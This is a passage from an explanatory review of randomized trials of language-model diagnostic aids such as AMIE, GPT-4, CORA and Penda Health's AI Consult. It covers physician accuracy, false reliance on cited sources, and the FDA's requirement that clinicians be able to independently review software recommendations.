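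The internists studied by McDuff and colleagues gained more from their model. Each first wrote a list of diagnoses unaided, then revised it using either search or AMIE. According to the 2023 preprint, the correct diagnosis was among the top ten in 51.7 per cent of the lists made with AMIE, 44.4 per cent of those made with search and 36.1 per cent of those made unaided. AMIE alone did better than the internists who used it, at 59.1 per cent.

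Models may help physicians more with treatment decisions than with diagnosis. In a second trial from Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing the patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with references alone (interval 2.7 to 10.2). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies, reports that the GPT-4 group also spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, since physicians can score higher on questions with no single right answer by thinking of more things. According to the same review, the two trials differed in tasks and scoring, so they don't show that models are generally better at management than at diagnosis.

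### Whether the model should answer before the physician

Some of the researchers from Goh's trial suspected that an ordinary chatbot was the wrong tool. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 long instructions for working through a case in a fixed way. The physician and the model each analysed the case. The model then compared the two analyses, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis, including the physician's. Pople had wanted CADUCEUS to do something much like this.

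Seventy physicians, nearly all internists, worked on the same six cases as in Goh's trial. Twenty-seven of them saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using ordinary references, and then saw the model's analysis.

The 43 physicians who worked on their own first scored 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after reviewing the model's analysis. The 27 who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent. This difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). But only 4 of the scoring scheme's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. On those 4 points, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). Early suggestions were also the only ones with a significant effect in the trial of general practitioners with simulated patients.

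The other 15 points are for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the findings that support or oppose them. A language model fills in such a grid thoroughly within seconds, while a physician with about nine minutes may write down less than she knows. GPT-4's score of 92 per cent in Goh's trial is therefore not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly.

Everett's trial had no separate control group, so part of the rise from 75 to 82 per cent may come from a second look at the cases, as in Friedman's trial of QMR. A second look cannot explain the gain of the 27, but that gain was measured against other people's first attempts.

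The order also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3 per cent of the cases where the model went first, and in 48 per cent of those where it had already read the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. A physician who states her diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may partly get her own opinion back, as may have happened to some of QMR's users.

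### When the model is wrong

After the 43 physicians in Everett's study saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases. Scores fell in 12 cases, about 8 per cent of the total, nearly always by one point. One physician noticed that the model had described the patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, which is too low to count as one. The model agreed as soon as she pointed this out, but it had not caught the error itself.

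Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied such errors more closely in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses a language model to answer from the results, with links to the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

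After consulting the language model, the physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This study also had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without the model, though a second look alone is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 12 points.

The important cases are the 48 in which the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. She kept her answer in 31 of them (65 per cent). It depended heavily on the citations:

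| What the physician made of CORA's sources | She took up CORA's answer when it was right and she was wrong | She kept her own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed to support CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. The sample is small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so those who were less sure of their own answers may have been readier to see support for CORA's. But it is hard to call them careless, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, against 65.8 per cent of the others. Trusting a supported answer was a good policy overall, but it failed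 when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

The physicians in the 1980 Stanford survey wanted explanations above all. Explanations help a physician decide when to believe a program, but a convincing source can also lead her to abandon a correct diagnosis that she would have kept if the program had given no support for its answer.

### A program that speaks up unasked

Those trials used written cases and physicians who had set time aside. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model with ordinary patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who treat every kind of illness after three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. They are not physicians, so the results may not carry over to clinicians with more training.

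The clinician steered Penda's first version of the program, in 2024, by clicking a button in the patient's record and choosing what she wanted advice on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

Penda therefore rebuilt it. In the new version, AI Consult, GPT-4o checks the record each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks comments that she can open or ignore. A red warning must be acknowledged before she can continue, though she doesn't have to change anything. Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to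 the patient and was uncomfortable about changing it.

In this design, the clinician conducts the visit and makes the diagnosis, unlike in the Greek Oracle model, but she does not decide when to consult the program, as she would with a steered tool. The program can therefore point out an oversight that she would not have asked about.

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, in a study covering 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the program, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2), or one fewer in about 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

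The raters saw only the notes, so a program that prompts fuller notes will make care look better even where the patient gets the same treatment. The largest fall, 32 per cent, was in history-taking errors, the category most open to this problem. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance on whether the diagnosis was an error (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, whose model the program used, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

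Patients seen with AI Consult did not clearly do better. At a follow-up call after eight days, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients did not answer the call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested patient outcomes in a larger trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinical officers had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not.

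Michigan Public (2026), an American radio broadcaster, reported this as a 23 per cent decrease in failures. That figure matches the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which allows for differences between clinics and clinicians. Those differences were large, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the patients seen with the program and 9 per cent of the rest. The adjustment is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after it and is not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care", and that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

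Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis in a clinician's notes appropriate when the clinician had the program (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36). But the trial found no gain in several specific tasks, including correct use of antibiotics and diagnosis of high blood pressure.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these visits, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or disregard the advice was unjustified in 71.6 per cent of the visits. This suggests that disregarding good advice was a bigger problem at Penda than accepting bad advice.

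### Why the model outscores the physician who uses it

In all four trials below, physicians using a model scored lower than the model alone. The last column for Chanda's trial comes from adding the published counts of who was right.

| Trial | What the score measures | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in the top ten | 36.1% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
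| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point scheme | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | The same scheme | 75% | 82% (physician first), 85% (model first) | 87 to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Everett's paper gives both 87 and 90 per cent for the model alone, and neither figure differs significantly from what the physicians in the study achieved with the model.

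One explanation is that physicians use the model badly. They ask poor questions, hold on to their first idea, or reject good advice, and training or a better interface would help them use it better. Goh and colleagues favoured this view, and suggested teaching physicians to write prompts or building the prompts into hospital software. The other explanation is that physicians cannot improve the model's answers on this kind of task by guiding it. The model has the same written case and makes fewer mistakes, so a physician who changes its answer will usually make it worse.

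Goh's trial does not show which explanation is correct because, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, it did not measure why physicians failed to reproduce the model's advantage. Physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, as one would expect if poor steering were the cause. But the confidence interval for the frequent users' gain runs from −7 to 16 points, so they may not have gained anything either.

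The comparison with Everett's trial is more informative because both trials used the same cases, the same scoring scheme and a version of GPT-4. A tailored set of instructions apparently raised the gain from 2 points to between 7 and 10. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, but it may not explain the whole difference, because their physicians were also more used to generative AI a year later and different graders did the scoring. The way a model presents its advice seems to matter in other fields too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, attributes differences between groups of physicians who all had GPT-4's help to the format of the model's explanations.

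Penda's experience also supports the first explanation. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as colleagues for whom the program ran invisibly. Penda then made the program faster, coached the clinicians, and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent, while it stayed at 40 per cent among the others. Clinicians with AI Consult made 6.4 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than the others in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 16 per cent fewer afterwards.

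But Penda's clinicians mostly learned to follow the program's advice, and Everett's physicians also scored closer to the model when they saw its answer first. If training and better interfaces only bring physicians closer to the model's own score, they show that physicians can be taught to defer to it. To show that physicians' judgement adds something, a trial would have to find that physicians and the model together beat the model alone, and none of the four trials found this.

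Chanda's counts allow a more direct test, because they show who was right in each of the 736 decisions, before the physician saw CORA's answer:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473 | 171 |
| CORA wrong | 48 | 44 |

A physician who always accepted CORA's answer would have been right in 644 cases (87.5 per cent). One who always chose correctly between CORA's answer and their own would have been right in 692 (94 per cent). The physicians therefore knew things that the program did not, and could have added 6.5 points to its score. In the 219 cases where only one of the two answers was right, however, they ended up with the right answer 141 times (64 per cent). They would have been right 171 times (78 per cent) if they had always sided with CORA.

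Both explanations are partly true in this trial. Steering by the physicians could have improved the results, but they were not good enough at telling when to overrule the program. A better display of the evidence might help them, although the evidence is what misled them in the 15 cases.

Physicians probably have less room to steer the models as the models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct. The physicians in Chanda's trial used a version of CORA that ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93 per cent of a larger set of 2,207 questions correctly. These questions come from public collections that may have been in the models' training data, so the models' real advantage could be smaller. On questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from case reports published after the models' training, GPT-5 with CORA got 80.5 per cent.

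The evidence for the second explanation also comes from a narrow kind of task. All four trials used written cases, so what a physician might notice at the bedside could not affect the score. Bedside observations could affect the results of Penda's studies in Nairobi, but those studies had no group in which the model worked without a clinician, and it is difficult to see how they could have. Because written cases are so limited, Goh and colleagues caution that their result does not justify leaving diagnosis to a model without a physician's oversight.

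### The American rule on independent review

American law does not settle which explanation is right, but it gives software makers a reason to keep the physician in charge of the conclusion. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside that definition is not subject to the FDA's device rules.

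Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA calls decision support software "non-device" if it meets several conditions and regulates the rest as devices. The most relevant condition here, set out in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the maker must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them for a diagnosis or treatment decision about a particular patient.

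The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size. They note that the agency's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in artificial intelligence, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of that version.

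The revised guidance keeps the requirement of independent review. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give professionals its intended use, intended patients, required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the makers developed and validated the algorithm. These items describe the program in general, but to judge one diagnosis, a physician also needs to know which of the patient's findings it depends on.

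Time pressure counts against an exemption. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that a professional may be unable to review the basis of advice intended for a time-critical decision, but it has not said which decisions are time-critical. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A program may therefore have the most difficulty qualifying in an emergency department, where o1-preview's lead over physicians was greatest when patients arrived.

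A program that takes in the findings and returns only the name of a disease gives the physician nothing to review. It would therefore be a device, which the law allows if its maker satisfies the FDA's requirements. The condition on independent review does not depend on who asks the questions. A Greek Oracle program that conducted the whole consultation might meet it by explaining the grounds for its diagnosis, as INTERNIST-1 might have done by printing its lists of explained and unexplained findings. A steered tool that answered a physician's question without giving grounds probably would not meet it.

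A language model complicates the rule because it can produce reasons for almost any answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a model's answer may not reflect the sources it cites, even when they look relevant. The rule also depends on what the maker intends the professional to be able to do, but safety depends on what she does. The physicians in Chanda's trial could see the sources and were instructed to judge whether they supported the answer, which is about as much independent review as one can expect in a busy clinic. Yet when a wrong answer that seemed well supported contradicted their correct one, they kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases.
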